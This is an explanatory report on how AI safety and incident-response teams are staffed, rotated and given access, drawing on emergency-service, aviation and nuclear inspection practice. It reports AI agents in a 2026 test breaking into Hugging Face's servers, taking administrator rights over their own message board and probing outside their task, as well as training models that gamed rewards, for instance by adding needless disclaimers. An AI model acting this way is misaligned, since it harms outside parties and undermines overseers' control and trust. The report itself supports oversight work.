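# Staffing AI safety and incident-response teams: permanent cores, added specialists and rotation

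## What AI safety teams do and why their membership changes

AI safety teams test artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities, watch how companies train and use those models, and respond when a model causes harm. Their membership changes because different jobs need different specialists. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist, while finding out how a model got into another company's servers takes someone who can read network records. Few organisations can keep both on staff until they are needed, so many have a small permanent group and add people for particular jobs.

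Few organisations do this work on the most capable models, called frontier models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build such models and employ their own safety staff. METR, a nonprofit, tests how much AI models can do without human help. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Transluce builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave. Agents are models that take many steps on their own through software. Two government bodies also test frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

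### Three tasks

Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. One such test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs it with its usual safety filters switched off to find out the most a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in the company's own trials. It takes a security specialist to work out whether those 198 are very hard or broken.

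Oversight covers training runs, the company's own use of its models and its managers' decisions, all of which a test of one model leaves out. In early 2026 METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's permission, but could not have made them highly robust. That judgement depends on each company's monitoring and controls as well as on the models, so the assessors needed people who understand how a company runs its systems.

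Incident response means containing, investigating and reporting a failure. In July 2026, while taking the ExploitGym test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's responders stopped the test runs, warned Hugging Face, and began reconstructing what the agents had done. Within days, the evaluation had become an incident that the people who knew the test could not handle alone.

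### One team, from evaluation to incident

METR, an outside organisation, went through the same change. On 26 June 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than five weeks later it had people on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the break-in, and an unreleased research model accounted for nearly all the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team consisted of two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

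A *permanent core* is the people who stay on a safety team between missions and keep its methods, records and authority. Wijk and Cotra came from METR's core and brought its standing rules with them, including the refusal of payment. A *mission module* is a person or group with a particular skill that the core adds for one task and releases afterwards. Greenblatt was a one-person module. The labels depend on whose team is treated as the core. For OpenAI, the core was its own responders, and the whole METR team was a module. The computer-security firm CrowdStrike was another. OpenAI (2026) announced that CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's account of what the models had done on the networks involved.

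A *secondment* is a temporary posting to another organisation or unit, after which the person returns to their original job. Greenblatt's arrangement was close to a secondment, since he remained on Redwood's staff. So was an earlier one, in which METR sent an employee to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring to find weaknesses, an unusual task for a secondee. METR published the results in March 2026.

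A *surge* is a rapid, temporary increase in staff during a crisis or a peak of work. METR's investigation reached such a peak, but its team stayed at three people. They planned two days on site and stayed for six, over three visits. The material grew from about 285 transcripts (full records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) to about 1,300, many of them millions of words long. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credit, and OpenAI raised the team's processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. This let three people cover the material, but they could check only samples of the agents' work. METR acknowledges that the agents showed worse judgement than human researchers, and that one left a large amount of data out of a draft figure without anyone noticing for some time.

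*Rotation* is the planned replacement of people in a post or on a team after a set time. None of METR's moves between June and August was a rotation, because people moved to where they were needed and nobody took over a post on a fixed date. Bank supervision is a clearer example. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers the access of employees in October 2026, it compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. This is his opinion from experience, and he gives no figures. Still, METR's difficulty in reading 1,300 transcripts from one incident somewhat supports his concern about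 the volume of work.

### The skills each task adds

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrow reviews of Anthropic's models. Investigating a break-in requires network forensics, which reconstructs an intrusion from the traces it leaves in computers. CrowdStrike did some of this work for OpenAI. Forensics can establish what the agents did but not why, so OpenAI also needed engineers who understand training. They went back through the records of earlier runs and found that a model had received positive reward for probing computer systems outside its task, and that this probing had become more frequent during one run.

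Lawyers and communications staff come in early too, because someone must decide which outside companies to warn, what the law or a contract protects, and how much to tell the public while the facts are still being established. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, a day after linking its agents to it, and published its technical report on 26 August. METR spent part of its time agreeing with OpenAI on how to describe the passages OpenAI removed from METR's report. California has sued OpenAI over the incident and others like it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

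OpenAI wrote that harmful behaviour by AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training). It now plans to name in advance which teams must join a response.

### Access, speed and mandate

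A team with all the right skills can still fail if it lacks *access*, meaning permission to see and use models, training data, logs, code, premises and staff. METR's predecessor, a group within the Alignment Research Center, had too little access when it tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* recalls the group's statement that reliably judging the model's risky capabilities would require it to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training for the test). By 2025 access had widened. For one review of a risk report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

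METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut the model down and closed it even to its own researchers. Without logs, an investigator can do little more than repeat the company's account, and partial information can mislead. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit, the team learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

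*Speed* is how soon a team can begin useful work after something starts to go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company. But the facts support the argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the break-in, so there would have been no pre-release test.

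A late response can also make evidence less reliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the record in any important way, but cannot rule it out. OpenAI has since set tighter deadlines. Its monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

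*Mandate* is what a team has authority to do: investigate, publish, escalate, or stop a training run or a release. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a software store as a message board. They had the logs and time to act, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain whether the staff doubted their authority or misjudged the danger. Its remedies address both possibilities, with fixed triggers for escalation and clearer rules on who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

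Outside evaluators more often face restrictions when they publish. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, may publish without approval, and Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could state whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. The agreed scope let METR explain a great deal about the agents but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

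Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The list omits the power to stop anything. It also omits speed, perhaps because a team that already works in the building has less need to hurry.

### Two kinds of familiarity

*Team familiarity* is how much a team's members have worked together before. People who know each other's habits spend less time settling who does what, which matters on a two-day visit. *Familiarity with the inspected party* is how long or how often an inspector has dealt with the organisation under inspection. It helps the inspector know which records exist and whom to ask, but it can also make the inspector reluctant to give offence.

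METR describes that pull in its own work. It writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that during the investigation its team was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. The usual rules on independence do not address this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it for money or operations. An evaluator could meet these conditions and still have spent years on friendly terms with the people under review.

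Research from other fields has produced different findings on familiarity among colleagues and familiarity with the host company, so it matters which of them a staffing rule changes. Keeping a group at one company for years increases both. Moving the same group to a different company keeps the colleagues together but separates them from the host they know.

### What each kind of evidence can show

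Operating doctrine, the written procedures of emergency services, security agencies and inspectorates, records what experienced organisations believe they have learned, but it seldom includes measurements of whether the procedures work. Expert rankings have the same weakness. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) placed incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities, but this ranking is informed opinion rather than a test of their value. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell related services.

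Most of the direct evidence on AI teams comes from case reports and dates from 2026. Case reports are detailed enough to show which constraint mattered and when, but the participants usually write them, and nobody can observe how the same incident would have gone with a different team. Policies, laws and contracts show what a team is formally allowed to do, but a right to halt a training run may go unused for years.

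Observational studies compare many teams or inspections and can measure differences between them. But managers do not assign people at random, so if the best staff tend to stay together, a stable team will look better than stability alone would make it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning teammates or working rules, so they provide the strongest evidence that one arrangement caused a better result. However, they often use short tasks or settings very different from an AI company, and a result from a one-hour exercise among strangers may not hold for investigators who must review a thousand transcripts by a deadline.

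## Operating doctrine: how emergency, security and inspection bodies add specialists to a core

Fire services, computer security teams and government inspectors worked on this staffing problem for decades before AI companies faced it, and they wrote down their methods. Their manuals describe what they do and why, but do not measure the results. An AI safety team can therefore borrow a design from them but needs other sources for evidence that it works.

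### The Incident Command System

The Incident Command System is a standard way of organising an emergency response around fixed roles, with changes in who fills them. American fire services developed it in the 1970s, after California wildfires brought together crews from many agencies with no common chain of command. Since 2004 it has been part of the US government's national system for managing all kinds of incidents.

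The first qualified person to arrive takes command. If a crew of four is first to reach a burning warehouse, its officer becomes the *incident commander*, the one person who directs the response and assigns its roles. At first, the officer also handles planning, supplies and record-keeping. *NIMS Basic* (2006), a manual from the US emergency management agency FEMA, sets the general rule that when nobody fills a function, the next level up performs it, so a single officer can cover every function.

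If the fire spreads, the commander adds functions, usually by appointing section chiefs. The main sections are operations (the firefighting itself), planning, logistics, and finance and administration. FEMA tells commanders to staff only the functions the task needs, so the response to a small chemical leak may never have a logistics chief.

Span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor, determines when the structure needs another layer. The usual guideline is three to seven people, with five as the target. When an eighth crew reaches the warehouse, the operations chief divides the crews into groups and puts a supervisor over each.

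Emergency agencies sort crews, equipment and management teams into types by capability, so a commander can request a type and know roughly what will arrive, even from an unfamiliar agency. FEMA's *ICS Training Reference Guide* ties its courses to minimum qualifications for each position, including positions on standing "Type 3" management teams, a middle grade for incidents too large for the local service. An AI company that borrows forensic analysts would need something similar, such as an agreed list of the log systems each analyst can already read.

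Command can transfer when a shift changes or someone better qualified arrives. The outgoing commander briefs the successor on the situation, the plan and who is doing what, then tells everyone when the change takes effect. A higher-ranking officer does not take over just by arriving. As the work shrinks, the commander closes functions, returns their duties to the level above and releases units to their home agencies. Those agencies employ the permanent staff, while the commander has authority within the organisation set up solely for the incident.

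Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied one fire department to find out how its bureaucratic system could cope with fast-changing emergencies. They identified three factors. First, officers could change the structure quickly: they added roles, moved people between them, passed decisions to whoever had the relevant expertise, and pulled everyone back to start again when a plan failed. Second, crews could improvise within limits. Third, officers worked to maintain a shared picture of the incident so that people doing different jobs did not act on conflicting accounts.

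This helps explain why teams with fixed roles can change members. A planning chief who arrives at midnight knows whom to report to, what the commander expects and which decisions belong to operations, without having met anyone there. That knowledge comes from earlier training, so fixed roles are of little help to a newcomer without it. Bigley and Roberts studied a single department and had no comparison group. Researchers have tested the idea more directly in hospitals by measuring how fixed roles affect teams with changing members, and a later section gives their results.

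Critics doubt that the system is as flexible elsewhere. *Emergency Incident Management*, a study of fire and emergency services, examined, among other questions, whether the system enables or constrains the flexibility that unpredictable incidents demand. A chain of command covers only the people who accept it, and large disasters draw in charities, companies and volunteers who do not answer to the commander. These groups coordinate by adjusting to one another, and a command chart does little to help them do so. An AI company would have the same difficulty. Hugging Face, for example, had its own systems to protect and no reason to take orders from OpenAI's responders.

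Another objection is that incident command relies on a central staff to combine reports into one picture of the incident. This works for facts that everyone interprets the same way, such as the position of a fire engine. If specialists disagree about what the facts mean, a central summary can hide the disagreement.

During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to learn what the threat was while fighting it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* covers the agency's changes to the incident command model. The break-in at Hugging Face posed a similar problem, since investigators needed weeks to work out what the agents had done and why.

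### Computer security teams and on-call rosters

A computer security incident response team handles intrusions into an organisation's systems. Its permanent members are usually a few analysts who watch for alerts and maintain the procedures. When an alert passes a set level of severity, they bring in the engineers who run the affected system, forensic specialists, lawyers and sometimes an outside security firm.

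Teams differ in their authority to disconnect a system. Some can do it themselves, some need the owner's agreement, and others can only advise. A team that is unsure of its authority may limit itself to advice, which is one possible explanation for why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run continue on 27 June.

Someone has to answer the alert, so these teams need a roster. Google has published unusually specific rules for one in Google's *Being On-Call*. The rules are for site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, so they address outages rather than attackers. Google wants these engineers to spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. With two people on call at any moment, a primary and a secondary, and shifts of a week, the 25% limit gives a minimum team of eight:

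2 people on call ÷ 8 engineers = 25% of each engineer's weeks.

Google prefers two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers at each, so that nobody has to work nights. It accepts that coordinating between the sites takes extra effort.

A roster can also be too large. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely handle the live system become overconfident or underconfident and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. If two engineers are on call each week, a 13-week quarter has room for at most 26 engineers serving once each, or 13 serving twice.

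Google also limits the workload to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes an average of six hours, counting the search for the cause, the repair and the written review. Engineers typically have five minutes to respond to a problem with a service the public uses and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Google derives the five-minute deadline from its reliability targets. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter.

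The six-hour average is a poor guide for AI incidents, since METR's team needed six days on site for a single break-in. But the reason for the 25% limit still applies. The people who answer alarms on an AI safety team are often the ones who run its evaluations, and they cannot plan on uninterrupted work during a week on call.

At Google, the on-call engineer can escalate to the developers of the affected service, who usually have a 24-hour roster. If an incident involves several teams, or if nobody can estimate how long it will last, Google recommends a formal protocol with assigned roles. If overload persists for months, managers can lend the team an experienced engineer, and in extreme cases the engineers hand on-call duty back to the developers until the system improves. Like Google, AI safety teams will need separate plans for single incidents and for prolonged overload.

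Hiring takes longer than the other ways of adding specialists. Google's *On-Call* describes a new team of seven in Mountain View that had three months to get ready. The team consisted of a technical lead, another experienced reliability engineer, a transfer from product development and four new hires. Most of the company's reliability teams expect new hires to need three to nine months before going on call. The team worked through a checklist of about two dozen topics and acted out recent incidents. After two months, the three longer-serving members began shadowing the outgoing team's shifts, and at three months they took over, with the old team as backup. The new hires joined the roster later, after shadowing those three.

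Google reports that service quality did not suffer. This is the company's own account of one success, with no comparison team, and the newcomers had colleagues at two other sites who already knew the services. An AI company that starts recruiting on the day of an incident is unlikely to have its new people ready before it ends.

### The NTSB's go team

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not run the emergency response. Its permanent staff of about 400 includes specialists who take turns on call. The NTSB says those on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. It describes a weekly rotation whose members can leave for an accident within a few hours (NTSB, 2019). After a first assessment of a reported accident, the head of the office for that kind of transport decides whether to launch an investigation.

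An investigator-in-charge leads the group that travels, called the "go team". Each specialist takes one part of the problem. After an air crash, these parts include the engines, the wreckage, air traffic control, the weather, the crew's performance and the survival of those on board. In a major case, someone also comes to help the families, and a member of the Board comes as spokesperson with a press officer, so the investigator-in-charge does not have to deal with the media.

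Most of the added people come from organisations with an interest in the outcome. The NTSB designates organisations such as the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union as *parties*. Their technical employees join working groups under NTSB specialists. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, is by law a party to every air investigation. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

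This lets a small agency carry a large caseload, though its figures for that caseload differ. NTSB's *The Party System* gives about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 others a year, while NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives about 1,200 and 60. The two sets of figures work out to between three and six cases a year per employee, and many employees are not investigators.

An engine maker's engineers know the engine better than anyone at the NTSB, and they also have a reason to find the fault elsewhere. The NTSB's rules try to get the knowledge without the influence:

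- Only people with needed technical skills may take part. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants, and where practicable it also excludes people with a direct part in the accident.
- Representatives must hand over all relevant information, and they may not release findings to the public. If their company conducts its own internal review, it must share the results with the investigator-in-charge.
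- Parties help to collect facts and then leave. NTSB staff do the analysis alone, although a party may submit its own proposed findings for the public record.
- The NTSB can remove a party that withholds information or disrupts the work.

The agency also sets rules for how borrowed specialists leave. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* includes guidance requiring every member of a working group to review and sign the group's field notes, and the investigator-in-charge to approve them, before anyone goes home. A member who disagrees still signs, but adds the objection. AI evaluators could copy this with almost no extra work, so that each borrowed analyst leaves a checked record of their findings, including anything they disputed.

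The NTSB's authority would be much harder to copy. Regulations reprinted by the NTSB (2022) allow its investigators to enter the site, take the wreckage, question witnesses and subpoena evidence. The agency alone decides how and when anyone tests that evidence. The investigator-in-charge runs the field investigation even when a Board member is present. The NTSB's investigation has priority over any other federal agency's inquiry, except where investigators suspect a crime. Emergency responders still command the scene, and the investigator-in-charge works with them to protect evidence.

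An aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. No such rule required OpenAI to preserve its agents' message board.

In METR's investigation, OpenAI rather than METR held the evidence. An AI evaluator could adopt working groups and signed notes, but without legal power it would still depend on the company for everything it saw.

Even with these powers, the NTSB draws criticism for relying on outsiders. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the independence of its aviation investigations for this reason and describes a fatal crash where NTSB investigators did not go to the scene. The NTSB limits the parties' influence on its conclusions by removing them before the analysis, but they can still influence the facts it relies on, because an NTSB specialist may need the manufacturer's engineers to explain what a part was supposed to do.

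### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power, bases some inspectors at the plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and the NRC stationed 20 at plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

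The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Inspectors from its four regional offices do the work that needs other skills, much of it on a schedule. METR's six researchers at Anthropic outnumber the resident inspectors at any ordinary plant, but a resident inspector has the support of a regional office and a detailed inspection programme.

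Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, and the NRC tries to stop them from growing too close to the people they inspect. It discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend and requires them to disclose existing relationships with the plant's staff. According to the NRC (2022), a resident could stay at one plant for at most seven years. Residents also inspect other sites, and the NRC (2026) requires those based at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year elsewhere.

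A new resident inspector does not know the plant, so the same instructions for fuel facilities provide for about three months of overlap with the outgoing one. An overlap of more than six months needs a senior manager's approval. A company that rotated embedded evaluators this way would, like the NRC, have to pay two people for one post during each handover.

Tour limits can also leave a programme with fewer experienced staff. In the 1990s the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to weigh objectivity against continuity when deciding how long assignments should last. The NRC (1997) reported that the average experience of resident staff had fallen and that departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. These programme-wide trends do not show that the tour limit was the cause. The section on inspectors and auditors covers studies of how rotation affects inspection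 results.

Resident inspectors are already at the plant when something goes wrong, so they respond first and advise NRC managers, who decide what the agency does. The NRC may send a reactive inspection team after a serious event, and it chooses the size of the inspection based on how serious the event was and how much it raised the risk of damage to the reactor core. The smallest is a special inspection, which usually draws on the regional office. An augmented inspection team adds experts from headquarters or other regions. For the most serious events, the agency sets up an incident investigation team, with a leader from outside the region and members who had no significant role in licensing or inspecting that plant.

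Inspection bodies usually prefer people who know the site, but the NRC prefers people unfamiliar with the plant for its incident investigation teams. A resident inspector's knowledge is valuable on the first day, but the investigators may have to ask whether the NRC's own inspectors missed something. METR may face the same conflict at Anthropic if a model causes harm after METR's researchers have spent months inside the company. Under the NRC's approach, those researchers would advise and other people would investigate.

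### Owners for what AI agents do

Few proposals apply this kind of doctrine to AI systems. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) proposes owners, alarms and powers for teams whose software includes AI agents. In ordinary software, the team that wrote a component is responsible for it, and an alarm sounds when the component fails. But an AI agent can cause harm through a series of permitted steps that produce no error. Nobody is on call for the series as a whole, even if every tool in it has an owner.

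Iyer therefore assigns an owner to each place where such failures arise:

| What needs an owner | Who owns it | What raises the alarm | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's behaviour | The person responsible for that tool | The tool's effect differs from its declared effect | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| An agent's chain of actions | The owner of the agent or workflow | A trace of the actions shows an effect outside the task | Stop the run and isolate the workflow |
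| The boundary between two teams | One person whom both teams name | Outputs vary more than the receiving team expects | Roll back both sides and correct the records |
| The model version | The model's owner | Behaviour drifts or quality falls | Restore the old version and check what it affected |
| Unannounced changes | A change owner | A detector finds a new model, prompt or tool state | Freeze or block the change |

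The usual remedy, restoring an earlier model, repairs a team's own system, but another team may already have sent letters or altered accounts based on the faulty output. Iyer's shared rollback gives someone authority to correct both the system and the other team's actions. This suits two teams in the same company. It would not have worked for Hugging Face, where OpenAI could shut down its model but could not repair another company's servers.

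Iyer tests the scheme in a model. For each failure, a team scores from 0 to 2 on each of its abilities to detect the problem, contain it, and escalate it to someone accountable, for a total of up to 6. In one case, a new version of a model gives the same answers on average but varies more, and another team's software begins to fail occasionally. No alarm covers the change (0), someone can restore the old version once they find the cause (1), and neither team owns the problem (0), so the total is 1.

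Among teams built around AI agents, 5 of 15 cases scored 2 or lower. No case scored that low for conventional software teams or for teams that mix the two. When Iyer gave the AI teams owners for tools, action chains and boundaries and changed nothing else, all five cases scored above 2.

That result is weaker than it looks because the scoring awards points for having an owner. Iyer acknowledges that the main finding assumes such teams currently lack these owners. To support that assumption, Iyer offers public incidents and a panel of three engineering managers. The managers recognised the items from practice in 90 of 94 ratings, but two of them doubted that teams would adopt the main remedy at the boundary. The test included no real teams, so nobody yet knows whether named owners would stop an agent sooner. AI companies can already check for one failure on Iyer's list, in which an alarm sounds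 and nobody on duty has authority to act.

### What an incident does to a roster

Iyer does not say how many people it takes to fill such roles day and night. Suppose a safety team has a permanent core of 12, with two people on call each week while the other ten run scheduled evaluations. Each person is then on call one week in six, or about 17% of the time, which is well within Google's limit.

Suppose an agent breaks out of a test at a company with a core team of 12. The response needs an incident commander, an operations lead and a planning lead on each of two 12-hour shifts, which takes six people from the core. It also needs four forensic specialists per shift, so the company borrows eight. The response now has 14 people, and six members of the core remain. If two of those six go on call in case of a second incident, four are left for evaluations. Work that ten people would have finished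 in one working week will take four people two and a half weeks.

The roster cannot last long either. Each person on a daily 12-hour shift works 84 hours a week. Staffing three roles around the clock takes 504 hours a week, or 12.6 people working 40 hours each, which is slightly more than the entire core. Within days, the company will need to borrow people who can command, as well as the specialists it has already borrowed, or stop staffing the roles at night.

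Delayed access to the logs makes the first two days worse. If the eight specialists start at once but the company takes 48 hours to let them into the logs, they will work a combined 192 hours without seeing the main evidence. They can interview the engineers who ran the test and plan their searches, but the incident commander has to decide what to shut down without their findings. If the system deletes its logs after 24 hours, some of the evidence will be gone before the specialists can open it.

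The core can reduce the damage by copying the logs at the start and by running searches for the specialists. Assigning one person per shift to those searches would take two more people off evaluations, leaving two there. The company could instead approve named specialists in advance and test their accounts in an exercise. If their access then took two hours, only the first shift would wait, and the loss would fall from 192 hours to eight.

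## Case reports: how AI companies reorganise and reassign their own safety staff

The core of 12 in the roster example works as one team. A company can instead place its safety specialists in the teams that train models or build products, so that the biologist who tests for dangerous knowledge of pathogens sits beside engineers who can change the model. OpenAI may have moved from a central team to this arrangement in the summer of 2026, though it denies part of that story. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved large numbers of ordinary engineers into security work that year. Most public information about these moves comes from the companies or from press reports.

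### One central team or specialists in every team

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that OpenAI's old central team made it clear whose job it was to say that a model was too dangerous. Regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could all point to one named team afterwards.

A central team can also combine findings from different fields. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that was good at hacking and a training process that had rewarded probing outside systems. A cyber specialist and a training specialist working in separate teams might each have seen only one of those two factors.

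Another advantage of a central team is that its head does not have to meet the launch date. There is some evidence of pressure to meet launch dates at OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story published by DT Next, reports that months before the break-in, two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives added no protections and replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

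But those warnings did reach the company's top executives, and a central team reporting to them could have received the same answer. DT Next also reports that employees named the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as the people who made many of the daily security decisions. Which team the specialists belong to matters less if neither they nor their manager can overrule the person who sets the release date.

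The argument for placing specialists in other teams is that warnings filed with a central office can go unheeded, and the staff who write its assessments may not be the people who know the models best. A specialist who works with the engineers can show them the problem and watch them fix it.

Anthropic had a related difficulty with its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Some had flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about every environment that the automated monitors flagged, and problems began to arise faster than the company fixed them.

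In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. Its environment-quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. More than 10% of the environments in use had problems, and each of these had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could return to training. This combined the two arrangements, since the owners knew their tasks well enough to repair them but all had to meet one specification.

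Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss and expects its monitoring staff to work more closely with the environments' owners.

Working close to model training also saves time. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and discarded three days of training. A team that receives only the finished model would have found the habit much later, when going back would have meant discarding far more training. Anthropic does not say which team spotted it, so the case supports early access to training more clearly than any particular placement of safety staff.

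Much of the disagreement disappears once a company decides separately where specialists work and whom they report to. A cyber specialist can work every day with the engineers who train a model and still report to a head of safety, who decides on pay and promotion and takes up the specialist's objections. But the specialist then has to satisfy both the engineers and the head of safety, and the head of safety has to work harder to keep track of the safety work as a whole.

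### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by escaping control or helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. Its leader was Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026.

The first change that summer was to OpenAI's safety leadership. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, so the merger cannot have been a response to it.

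In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with responsibility for biological and cyber risk assigned separately. Scandinaro was staying at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent (2026) described the reported closure as part of a restructuring, and The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

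OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) printed the same statement word for word, so the two articles count as one source for the denial. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

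The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe senior specialists in charge of separate areas of risk, and neither claims that the work has stopped. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. The Financial Times reported that they work inside existing teams, while OpenAI described whom they report to. They could both be right if the specialists work in different parts of the company and report to Jain.

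That would still leave open whether anyone assesses a model's safety across all the areas at once. Jain is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI's statement says only that others report to her, not that she has this task. It also doesn't say whom she reports to. If she reports to the vice-president who now runs both safety and research, a cyber specialist's objection may end up with someone who is also responsible for getting models finished.

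Critics linked the report to earlier closures. In 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team and its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* also lists the Mission Alignment unit, closed in early 2026. That would make Preparedness at least the fourth such group to close, although both Adnkronos and The Next Web call it the third. The coverage also cites a complaint by Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, that OpenAI put shiny products ahead of safety. Adnkronos dates the complaint to his resignation in 2024, so it would have been about an earlier closure.

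The departures are better documented than what happened to the team. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, following Heidecke and the chief futurist, Josh Achiam. Scandinaro had led Preparedness for about five months. A permanent core would probably struggle to keep its methods and records in order with its leaders changing so often, whatever its formal structure.

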